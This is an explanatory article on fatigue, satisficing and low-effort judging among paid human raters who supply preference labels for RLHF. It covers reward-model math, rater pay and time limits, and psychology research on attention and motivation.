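# Rater fatigue and low-effort judging in paid human feedback for language models

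## How a rater's choice becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce the kind of answers that people judge to be better. The model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, and at that stage it reproduces bad patterns along with good ones. Developers then pay people, called raters, to compare or score its answers, and use those judgments to adjust the model. The method suits qualities that a reader can recognize but nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation helps. Most raters work through contracting firms or freelancing platforms.

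Rating is long, repetitive work, and a rater seldom faces any consequences for a wrong judgment. Some raters develop fatigue, a decline in attention or accuracy caused by time spent on the work. Others do low-effort judging from the start, which means choosing without the reading or checking that the task calls for, whatever the reason. Researchers have rarely measured either one directly in people who rate answers for AI companies, so much of the evidence comes from comparable work, simulations and theory. How much harm a careless choice does depends on how it is used afterward.

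### From one comparison to a trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the rating work at the AI company Anthropic. A rater types a request into a chat window and sees two answers. The rater picks the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continues from there. Raters typically make this choice about four times in a conversation. Each choice produces a preference label, a record of which answer the rater chose.

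Anthropic's interface also let raters mark how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting and ignored the scale for the rest, so every remaining label had equal weight, whether the rater had spent ten minutes checking or only glanced at the responses.

To train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking were highly correlated, so the team had to process them together to keep the model trained on them from overfitting. One inattentive ranking can therefore produce dozens of related labels.

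Developers usually make the reward model from a copy of the language model, altered to return a single number for any prompt and answer, and train it on the raters' labels. They then train the policy, the language model that will talk to users, to earn high scores from the reward model. The policy writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The raters' judgments reach the policy only through the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage.

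A policy that wanders too far produces text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, guard against this with a penalty. Their policy maximizes

score − β · log(p_now / p_start)

where p_now and p_start are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting policy give to the answer, and β sets how heavily the drift counts.

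### The formula and the loss

Something has to tie the reward model's numbers to the raters' choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, called the reward margin. A margin of zero gives a probability of 50 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularized the method in its present form, compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

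Training then adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all the labels:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The margin is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Each vote pushes the margin in proportion to the probability the model had given the rejected answer, so a vote for A pushes it up by 0.27 units and a vote for B down by 0.73. Across 100 comparisons like this one, the pushes cancel when 73 raters choose A and 27 choose B.

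So the margin measures how consistently raters chose. Bai and colleagues checked this on their helpfulness data and found that the predicted probabilities matched raters' choices very well. Mistakes on easy pairs also have a large effect on training. At a margin of 3, the predicted probability is 0.95, and a mistaken click moves the margin about twenty times as far as a correct one.

Christiano and colleagues made some allowance for rater error by assuming a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice is. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95 percent. The loss Ouyang and colleagues give for InstructGPT has no such term. A constant error rate is also more plausible for Christiano's raters, who compared video clips one or two seconds long, than for people comparing two answers of several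 hundred words each.

### Why one label per pair

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that most InstructGPT comparisons were each judged by only one rater because of cost. Paying a second rater to judge the same pair leaves less money for judging new pairs. Bai and colleagues openly favored collecting more data, hoping that its variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as much value for the money as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. Even a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF.

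Training a reward model on raters' choices is reasonable if each label is a noisy measurement of a stable judgment. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the assumption that a rater's wishes fit some fixed reward function and that the label depends on the rater, the example and random noise. Under this assumption, noise in one label matters little because the reward model learns from thousands of others as well. Casper and colleagues add that the assumption differs from reality in several ways.

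Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question in *Position* whether raters' preferences are stable. They find the assumption reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but doubtful when the question is contested or the content gives raters no reason for a preference. In one public dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another case, the model had repeated the prompt, and the same person scored it 47 once and 1 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues read the 47 as a sign of careless reading, but they doubt that carelessness explains most of the inconsistency, since it persisted among raters who passed attention checks. This is evidence against attributing all of the inconsistency to inattention, though passing an occasional check does not prove steady attention.

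### Four routes to the same label

An invented example helps distinguish the main causes of a bad or disputed label. A user owes $3,000 on a credit card at 24 percent a year and asks how long it will take to pay off at $150 a month. Answer A is 900 words long, with headings and a month-by-month table, and gives 22 months. Answer B is 700 words of plain paragraphs and gives 26 months. B is right because the card adds 2 percent interest every month, while the table in A adds interest only once a year. Four raters compare the answers, and all choose A.

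- Ines knows how card interest works and reads both answers, but she is in her sixth hour and her eye slides past the rows where the interest should appear. In the morning she would have caught it. Her label comes from fatigue.
- Marek is fresh and knows as much as Ines. He sees the headings and the table, decides that A looks thorough, and clicks. This is low-effort judging.
- Priya reads every line twice. She has never worked with compound interest and cannot tell whether 22 or 26 is right, so her label reflects an inability to judge the content.
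- Tom spots the mistake. He thinks a person in debt needs a plan to follow more than an exact end date, and he prefers A for its table. He holds a real difference of opinion.

The four raters' entries in the dataset are identical, but a break would help only Ines. Priya needs a calculator or a better-informed colleague, Marek needs a reason to read, and Tom may need no correction.

Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction. They class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and the inability to evaluate hard tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF. As evidence of that limit, they cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. The two problems can be hard to separate in practice, because a rater short of time may in effect lack information that is on the screen.

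In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of labeling projects. They classify fatigue and shortcuts, such as judging a text by its keywords, as "error," which they keep separate from subjectivity. They also point to causes outside the rater: instructions that do not settle the answer, and material that contains too little information. Raters can lose pay when these causes are confused. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated every disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, which does not fix an ambiguous task.

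In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of answers on which raters had disagreed in two preference datasets, and concluded that most of the disagreement came from taste or unclear prompts. Differences in length played a part in 38 percent of the cases they coded in one dataset and 44 percent in the other, while errors in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 percent. But the researchers inferred these causes from the text of the answers, which would look the same whether a rater liked long answers or used length to avoid reading. Their results therefore don't show how many of the choices came from each motive.

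*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends removing disagreement caused by inattention but keeping disagreement that reflects belief. This is sensible if one can tell the two apart, which *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) calls a difficult question. As a partial answer, it supplements raters' labels with records of how they read. In its data, raters who read less of an answer did not disagree more with others, so disagreement would have been a poor way to identify who had skimmed.

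### Random error and shared bias

If Marek had tossed a coin, any error in his label would have been random. Random errors don't consistently favor one kind of response, so averaging over many labels reduces their effect. This averaging happens even when each pair has only one label, because the reward model fits many similar pairs at once.

Marek, though, based his choice on the table rather than choosing at random. If other hurried raters do the same, their errors share a bias that averaging doesn't remove. Buying more labels from the same people only makes the biased result more certain. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) draws the corresponding distinction for disagreement among raters, where a model can learn systematic variation but not random variation.

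Fatigue, low effort and inability can each produce either kind of error, depending on whether the rater guesses or relies on a cue that other raters also use. Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to check facts much, and they report that raters often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. Training on such labels would tend to raise the score of answers with links, whether or not the links work. Agreement among the raters would not reveal the problem because, as Harvey and colleagues stress, people can agree while all making the same mistake.

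### Whose standard makes a label wrong

Whether Tom made an error depends on what the developer wanted from him. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater might play: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for a developer who has no time to judge every case. A label is wrong if the developer would have chosen differently, and the developer may overrule any label. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own rankings. Tom's label is a mistake if such a developer cares more about correct figures than about layout.

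When a label is used as evidence, it gives the developer a reason to believe something that does not depend on the developer's own view. The label may concern a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. If the credit card question is also treated as one of fact, all four raters are wrong. A label may also concern what some population prefers, such as which answer people in debt would rather receive. For that question, Tom's considered choice is useful data, worth much more than Marek's glance. Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence because it let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" means and selected them mainly for the quality of their conversations.

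When raters' choices are treated as authoritative, they count because of who makes them. A representative group may have the standing to settle a question on which reasonable people differ, such as whether a model should take a position in a political controversy. Such a label is not wrong because the developer disagrees with it. A careless label is still defective, because a rater who has not read the answers has not exercised the judgment that gives the label its authority.

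Quality control can check whether raters agree with each other and whether their answers match those the developer has marked as correct. Coyne considers both checks reasonable when raters extend the developer's own judgment or give evidence about facts. He advises against both when raters report a population's preferences or hold authority. A check that removes everyone who chose A would catch Marek but also remove Tom.

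Real projects seldom specify which role raters should play. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless," but not whose standard to apply. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may explain part of the disagreement among raters.

### Where human labels remain in use

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other sources of training signal alongside RLHF. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, recent work breaks quality down into a rubric of explicit criteria, which is applied by an AI judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a person.

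An AI judge can still depend on human preference labels. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains its judge on them, rewarding it when its separate scores for two answers rank them in the same order people did. Direct preference optimization, an increasingly popular method according to Coyne, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the labels, so a careless label affects the policy directly. Ghafouri and colleagues regard preference data as still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

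Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, while many newer teams make do with AI feedback. The exact mix of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown.

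## Time limits, pay and stakes in contracted rating work

AI companies publish little about their raters' working conditions, so outsiders depend on leaked documents and on workers who mostly speak anonymously. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and that there is less evidence about people who rank answers. Similarly, accounts of pay and deadlines often describe "data workers" in general, including people who label images or write example answers.

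Many of the available figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union that organizes workers at Google's parent company and its contractors. They surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the survey with union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. The introduction to the questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, lists supporting organizations "working to build worker power" among its aims. Workers with grievances had more reason to respond than contented ones, so the percentages may overstate how common the problems are in the whole workforce.

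### What a rater does in one task

In OpenAI's Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, describes the work based on instruction guides, internal chat channels and the rating system. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can be a whole conversation. Sometimes a summary of the user's earlier activity appears above it. The contractor then summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of answers. One guide defines an excellent answer as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a clear and suitably warm style.

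Having to write a summary makes it hard for contractors to skip the prompt entirely, and to write the critique they have to look at the answers at least briefly. But they can still comment on an answer's tone without checking its claims. OpenAI's reply to Cox was about privacy. The company said it filters out personal information before contractors see a conversation, and it acknowledged that some gets through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

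Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes similar work on Outlier, a freelancing platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist, reviews anonymized chats in 30-minute blocks and scores the answers against a rubric. If a user asked for a cover letter, she checks that it draws on the experience in the job description. If the answer contains science or mathematics, she looks it up. Other journalists compared the job to spot-checking the names, figures and main factual claims in an article.

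The chipmaker Nvidia asked for similar steps when it built a public preference dataset. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair of answers. Each person chose one of six strengths of preference, or rejected both answers, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. The instructions encouraged them to check facts on the web.

### Minutes needed and minutes allowed

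Adults read English nonfiction silently at about 240 words a minute, so reading two 600-word answers once takes about five minutes. Reading the user's prompt, rereading difficult passages and checking facts all take additional time.

The HelpSteer3 data give a rough check on this figure. The average answer has 1,695 characters and the average conversation before it has 2,638, so a rater comparing two answers has about 6,000 characters to read. At six characters per word, counting spaces, that is about 1,000 words, or a little over four minutes of reading. Programming tasks average about 7,500 characters, which would take over five minutes even if people read code as fast as prose. Some tasks are far longer than average because the length of the preceding conversation varies enormously.

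The credit card question from the previous section is a harder case because its two answers total 1,600 words, which take six minutes and 40 seconds to read, without checking any calculations. A rater who starts with answer A and stops after five minutes has read all of A and only the first 300 words of B.

Several workers report time limits shorter than this. In 2023, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by OSNews, some of Google's contractors had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. Reading two 600-word answers in that time would require reading 400 words a minute. In the interviews by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a contractor on Google projects described checking facts all day with five minutes per task. A former Outlier worker recalled projects that allowed an average of five minutes per task. Some of those tasks were as long as an essay, and the worker had to read the text,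 grade it and write feedback. A worker at the outsourcing firm Telus had five minutes to check each video for rule violations, though a video could last three hours.

An average of five minutes can be reasonable on a project where most items are short, but only if raters can use the time they save on short items for longer ones. The Telus worker described a separate limit on each task, with no pay for time beyond it, so time saved on one task could not be spent on another.

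Other tasks allow much more time. In The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), a former freelancer remembers having up to three hours to find an image, invent several questions about it and write ideal answers. That limit is therefore weak evidence of how long raters get for a comparison. Three hours was still tight, so some colleagues looked for images without pay before starting the timer.

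In the union survey, 69 percent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for their tasks. More than half of this group thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60 percent at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because of the time limit, and 33 percent did so frequently every week. Skipping a task one cannot finish properly is honest, but if careful raters pass on the longest comparisons, those comparisons may go to people who are willing to rush.

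### Speed, accuracy and unclear standards

When a company also uses speed to decide which raters to keep, a time limit affects their job security as well as the current task. A team leader told The Spinoff's freelancer that her work was good but too slow, and that she wasn't supposed to use all the available time. She never found out how fast she should work. One contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the person in charge of rating projects for Google had warned workers in a meeting that they would lose their jobs unless they worked faster.

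Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that reviewers on OpenAI projects watch for contractors who finish very quickly, because a chatbot may have done the work. The reviewers' instructions forbid them to tell a contractor what raised their suspicion, because this would help people hide their chatbot use.

That kind of secrecy has a good reason, but it also makes it harder for honest raters to improve. Only 14 percent of respondents to the union survey thought the standards for keeping their job were completely clear, while 36 percent found them very unclear. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, said that platforms say they don't explain suspensions because doing so would help scammers. She objected that honest workers then lose their income without learning why.

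Some raters have to meet a high accuracy target as well. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company, which supplies raters to Google, expected 97 percent accuracy. The worker said there was almost no training and the written guidance did not cover the range of answers that came up. A rater under pressure from both time limits and an accuracy target might reasonably try to guess which label a reviewer expects, and could score well without judging the answers.

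Poorly trained raters can also look careless. In the survey, 46 percent of respondents said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip material that required expertise they lacked, and instead encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. This change puts more raters in the position of Priya from the credit card example, whom more time would not necessarily help.

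### Pay and sudden loss of work

Companies that supply raters follow two main business models, according to SOMO, a Dutch research organization. Outsourcing firms such as Telus usually employ or contract workers to serve a client. Platforms such as Scale AI and Mercor draw on a large online pool of people who complete work by the task or project, though some platforms pay by the hour.

The median respondent in the union survey earned $15 an hour and had 29 paid hours a week. Part-time employees earned $14.60, while full-time employees and independent contractors earned about $21. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that pay at GlobalLogic started at $16 for general raters and $20 for "super raters," who usually had an advanced degree. People hired through staffing agencies made about two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

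Pay can be far lower elsewhere. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, describes a Venezuelan in Colombia who earns 5 to 25 US cents a task on five labeling platforms. Scale AI told AFP that it pays at least the local minimum wage. The workers in the story mainly label images and other data, so their pay is evidence of what comparable work pays rather than what people earn for judging chatbot answers.

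Unpaid time lowers the real hourly rate. Two-thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid when there were none. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, individual Outlier workers who counted all their unpaid time put their real earnings at about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These figures are a few workers' own calculations, not an average for the platform.

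Low or irregular pay can also contribute to fatigue, because it leads people to combine jobs. In the union survey, 55 percent of respondents had at least one other job. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that some full-time employees do side work after hours, even in the better-paid part of the industry. A session that looks short in a platform's records may begin after eight hours of work somewhere else. The Spinoff's freelancer quit late one night during an unpaid training session, when she found she could no longer read the instructions.

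Work can also disappear without warning. Thirty-one percent of the survey's respondents had been suspended, and 88 percent of those were not paid during the suspension. A former Outlier worker was suspended for three months, until a manager intervened, and suspected that an automated system had flagged the account by mistake. Hundreds of GlobalLogic raters lost their jobs in early 2025. A colleague told Fraizer that people found out when their logins failed on a Monday morning.

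GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google replied that the raters work for GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, which is responsible for their conditions. This division of responsibility makes it harder for a rater to get a bad deadline changed, because the rater's employer may not have set it and the company that wants the labels does not regard itself as the employer. Complaining may also be risky. Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, told Fortune (2025) that GlobalLogic restricted use of its internal social channels after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. He lost his job that month and filed a complaint with the federal labor board.

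### When skimming pays

A simple inequality shows how these conditions could affect a rater's choice. Let s be the number of minutes that skimming saves on a task and v the value of one minute to the rater. Let p be the chance that someone catches the skimming and L the rater's loss if that happens. A rater who cares only about time and money gains from skimming when

v · s > p · L

Suppose a comparison takes eight minutes to judge carefully and two minutes to skim. At $15 an hour, the six minutes saved by skimming are worth $1.50. If the only penalty is losing the $1.25 the task pays, skimming is worthwhile even if the company catches it every time. If the rater could instead lose a week's work, worth $435 at the survey's median pay and hours, skimming loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds about 1 in 290.

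Detecting raters who skim is harder than it sounds. When there are only two answers, a rater who guesses will choose the right one half the time. A wrong choice does not prove carelessness either, since careful raters also make mistakes. The threat of removal deters skimming only if skimming makes removal more likely. If a project removes 2 percent of its careful raters and 3 percent of those who skim, reading carefully lowers a rater's risk by only one percentage point. Arbitrary suspensions can therefore frighten raters without making them more careful.

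Insecure work also reduces what a rater stands to lose. A rater who expects a project to last another year has a year's income at stake, while one who expects it to end on Friday, however good the labels are, has only a few days' income at stake. The Spinoff's freelancer was assured that projects would last for weeks, but saw them end within days.

How much a rater gains by finishing a task early depends on how they are paid. Suppose raters are allowed five minutes for the comparison above. The table gives hourly earnings under three pay arrangements, all of which pay $15 an hour to a rater who takes exactly the time allowed and always has another task waiting.

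| Pay arrangement | Careful work (8 minutes) | Time allowed (5 minutes) | Skimming (2 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 per task | $9.38 | $15.00 | $37.50 |
| $15 an hour, with at most 5 paid minutes per task | $9.38 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Salary equal to $15 an hour | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |

Pay per task rewards speed, so this rater earns four times as much by skimming as by reading carefully. Hourly pay with a time limit does not directly reward finishing in two minutes instead of five, but it cuts the careful rater's earnings by more than a third. If tasks are scarce, an hourly rater may earn more by letting the timer run to the limit, which would make the time record look better without any additional reading.

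Unless a manager sets a daily quota, a salaried rater loses no money by spending eight minutes on a rating and gains only rest by skimming. A salary removes the financial penalty for careful work but gives the rater no reason to do it. This account is based on theory, not on reports from salaried raters.

On many projects, the Spinoff's freelancer earned $25 an hour for a set number of minutes, then about $14 an hour until the task timed out. If the timer ran out before she submitted, she lost the pay for the whole task, which gave her a reason to hurry in the last minutes. She sometimes submitted with less than a minute left and her heart racing.

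The inequality leaves out the harm that a bad label does to people who later use the model. A rater who doesn't care about those people has no reason to consider that harm, but one who does may read closely even when skimming would be more profitable. The inequality therefore predicts where raters are most tempted to skim, but not how many will.

### A contractor who chose at random

One contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, admitted to Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random while paying "zero attention to the results." At other times, they deliberately chose the worst answer to sabotage the training. Cox does not name the companies, so the account may not be about OpenAI's projects.

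Choosing answers at random adds only random error, whereas deliberately choosing the worst answer pushes the reward model in the wrong direction. The second behavior is sabotage rather than low-effort judging, because the rater has to read enough to tell which answer is worst.

The contractor doubted that any of this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. One person's labels are indeed a small part of a large dataset, but the dataset would be worthless if every rater reasoned this way. And when a developer buys only one label per pair, there is no second label to correct a bad one.

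One anonymous testimony shows that careless rating happens, but not how often. A person willing to confess to a reporter may be unusual, and most people who rate carelessly have good reasons to keep quiet. Cox also describes dismissals, but these don't establish a rate either. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had lost their work for using AI, which is only an impression and concerns a different kind of shortcut. Mercor, which hires contractors for OpenAI projects, told Cox that it prohibits using AI this way and removes anyone it confirms has done so.

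### Well-paid and committed raters

Some raters earn far more than the survey's median. Dawn reports that Outlier lists specialist work at $30 to $50 an hour. In Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), contractors who write scoring guides for Mercor call their pay excellent. Longreads quotes a feature in The Verge that mentions a playwright earning $10,000 a month from AI training work. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* summarizes an account of a project that pays freelancers at least $50 an hour, although they create training material and don't necessarily compare answers.

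Pay encourages care when it is well above what the rater could earn elsewhere, because then losing the job is costly even for someone who can quickly find another. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage. High pay alone does not necessarily make skimming less attractive. If a rater uses the saved minutes to do more of the same work, doubling the pay doubles both the value of those minutes and the loss from dismissal. The playwright probably has a lot to lose from dismissal, while a software engineer who earns $50 an hour for rating and could earn as much from other clients has less to lose.

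Many data workers also care about the work itself. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that people took pride in shaping AI output and often complained that unclear standards kept them from doing it well. One GlobalLogic worker had become skilled at judging answers for accuracy, tone and relevance, and enjoyed the job until her tasks changed without warning. This evidence comes from a report that is highly critical of the industry, which makes it more credible. The journalists who spoke to Nieman Lab, who were paid $17 to $35 an hour, described looking up facts as a normal part of the job. However, they were reporting on their own diligence, and nobody compared their accounts with their labels.

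*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI judges, reports a more favorable survey. All 11 annotators who answered its voluntary questionnaire found the work enjoyable and engaging, and 73 percent agreed that the pay was fair. But 55 percent also found the task repetitive, so enjoyment alone doesn't guarantee steady attention. Eleven respondents from one research project are too few to represent the workforce, and they may have been the project's most satisfied annotators.

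A stronger test would compare raters' labels with the conditions they worked under. Public preference datasets seldom allow this because, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they often include timestamps but usually lack records of time on task, breaks and workload. An outside researcher might know that a rater chose answer A at 11:40 at night, but not whether it was the first comparison of the shift or the ninetieth.

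## What fatigue and weak motivation do to judgment

In the credit card example, Ines and Marek both miss that answer A gets the interest wrong. Ines is looking for mistakes but can no longer keep her attention on the table, while Marek could pay attention but doesn't. Psychologists have mostly studied these failures separately. Survey researchers call Marek's behavior satisficing, which means giving an answer good enough to finish the task instead of the best he could give. Lapses like Ines's are the subject of research on vigilance.

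Unlike fatigue, satisficing can begin with the first comparison of the day. But reading feels harder to a tired person, so fatigue gives a rater another reason to satisfice. A drop in accuracy over a shift could therefore come from either fatigue or satisficing.

### Satisficing

The psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). To answer a survey question well, people have to interpret it, search their memory, form a judgment from what they find and match it to one of the options. Many have little reason to make this effort for an interviewer, so they settle for an answer that seems acceptable. They are more likely to do so when the question is hard, and less likely when they are able and motivated. Krosnick and Alwin had already examined the idea in *Satisficing* (1987), using data from the General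 Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

Comparisons are harder for raters when the answers are long, technical or close in quality. A rater's ability includes subject knowledge and reading speed. Motivation depends partly on pay and the risk of getting caught making little effort, and partly on whether the rater thinks the label matters. The contractor who chose answers at random because hundreds of others were rating too no longer thought their own labels mattered.

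Krosnick distinguishes weak from strong satisficing. In weak satisficing, people still look for relevant information and combine it, but incompletely or with a bias. A survey respondent might take the first option that seems reasonable. A rater might read answer A closely, find it plausible, and then skim answer B for anything obviously better. Another might check only the easiest criterion in the instructions and assume the rest are met. These raters still respond to content, so they would probably notice if B opened with an absurd claim.

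In strong satisficing, a person answers without looking for relevant information. A survey respondent might give every item on a list the same rating or pick an option at random. A rater can do the same by always clicking the left-hand answer or giving every answer five points out of seven. Requiring a written reason makes this more awkward, but a sentence like "A is clearer and more detailed" fits many pairs. Marek comes close to strong satisficing. He used something on the screen, but it had no bearing on whether the answer was right.

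Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues applied these ideas to RLHF in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (2023). They found no studies that had measured such response habits in RLHF, or the effect of motivation on label quality. They did note that crowd workers work mainly for money, while researchers who label data for their own model want the labels to be right.

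Ghafouri and colleagues list randomized presentation order as a way to detect satisficing. A rater who takes the first acceptable answer will tend to favor whichever answer comes first, and swapping the order exposes this. The check would miss a rater who always picks the longer answer, because swapping the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models careless rating as a coin toss, which amounts to a formula for strong satisficing. The rater treats a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise chooses at random. If a careful rater would choose A with probability p, the chance that the recorded label favors A is

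P(A) = η · p + (1 − η) · ½

Suppose careful raters choose A 90 percent of the time, and a rater is careful on 70 percent of comparisons (η = 0.7) and guesses at random on the rest. The label then favors A 78 percent of the time. The model assumes that η is the same for every pair, which is hard to reconcile with Krosnick's theory. If people satisfice most when the task is hard, η is lowest on the comparisons where careful reading matters most. The formula also doesn't account for Marek's choice, which was careless but far from random.

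### Attention over time

Research on vigilance began because radar operators in the Second World War missed signals late in their watches. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small, regular steps for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Within the first half hour, participants detected fewer of the jumps, even though they knew what to look for. Later researchers found similar declines in many other monitoring tasks.

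Psychologists disagree about why attention declines during sustained monitoring. Some think the work is hard and uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Others think the task is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. If overload is the problem, long and dense comparisons should harm raters' judgment most, and raters need rest. If boredom is the problem, a long series of trivial comparisons could be worse, and a change of task might help as much as a break.

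People may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling a signal from the background, or because they want more evidence before reporting one, even though they detect signals about as well as before. Similarly, a rater might stop noticing wrong figures, or might still notice them but become more reluctant to mark an answer down.

Unlike people watching a dial, raters set their own pace within time limits, make a decision on every item, and read varied texts. The rating task most like dial-watching is probably checking long, mostly correct answers for an occasional false statement. Vigilance research gives us reason to expect some decline in performance on that task, but it doesn't show how much.

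### Long shifts and long careers

Scoring language tests is much closer to rating model responses. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, compared 72 raters who scored spoken answers for the TOEFL, an English test used in university admissions. The raters worked under four conditions that differed in total scoring time per day and in how long they scored without a break. Of the roughly 14,000 recordings, 5,446 already had an established score, so the researchers could measure accuracy against those scores instead of relying on agreement among raters who might all be tired.

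Raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate and more consistent. They were also more productive, so their greater accuracy probably wasn't just a result of spending longer on each answer. Accuracy and consistency were highest with a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions. Overall accuracy was high, however, so fatigue reduced the quality of the work only slightly.

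This is some of the best evidence on paid judging, and it supports limits on continuous work. It doesn't separate fatigue from weak motivation, because people who know they face a long shift may save effort from the start. Kaufmann and colleagues cite survey research in which respondents changed their answers to reduce the burden they expected later. The tasks also differ, since test scorers judge short recordings against a fixed scale, while a rater may have to read 1,600 words and check a calculation.

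*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that workers who completed many small tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk kept up a steady percentage of correct work, although its researchers had expected quality to fall with repetition. They analyzed three large datasets, in which workers described images, answered questions or made yes-or-no checks. Workers' quality on their first few tasks strongly predicted their quality in the long run.

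That is evidence against the idea that repetition inevitably wears people down. But the people who complete thousands of tasks are the ones who chose to stay, and crowd workers can stop when they get tired, which is harder during a scheduled shift. An average over a long period can also hide a decline at the end of each session. Steady quality is not evidence against satisficing either, because someone who skims every task will also produce work of steady quality. If anything, the finding that early work predicts later work suggests that lasting differences in skill or habits mattered more than fatigue in these datasets.

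### Practice, speed and agreement

Practice can offset or hide the effects of fatigue. Essay raters tend to become more consistent with themselves as they gain experience, though not necessarily with one another. A rater who speeds up during the first week may be putting in less effort or may have learned the instructions.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes how three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled 3,565 tweets in that language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. They worked through seven main batches of 500, and their agreement fell from 92 in the first to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

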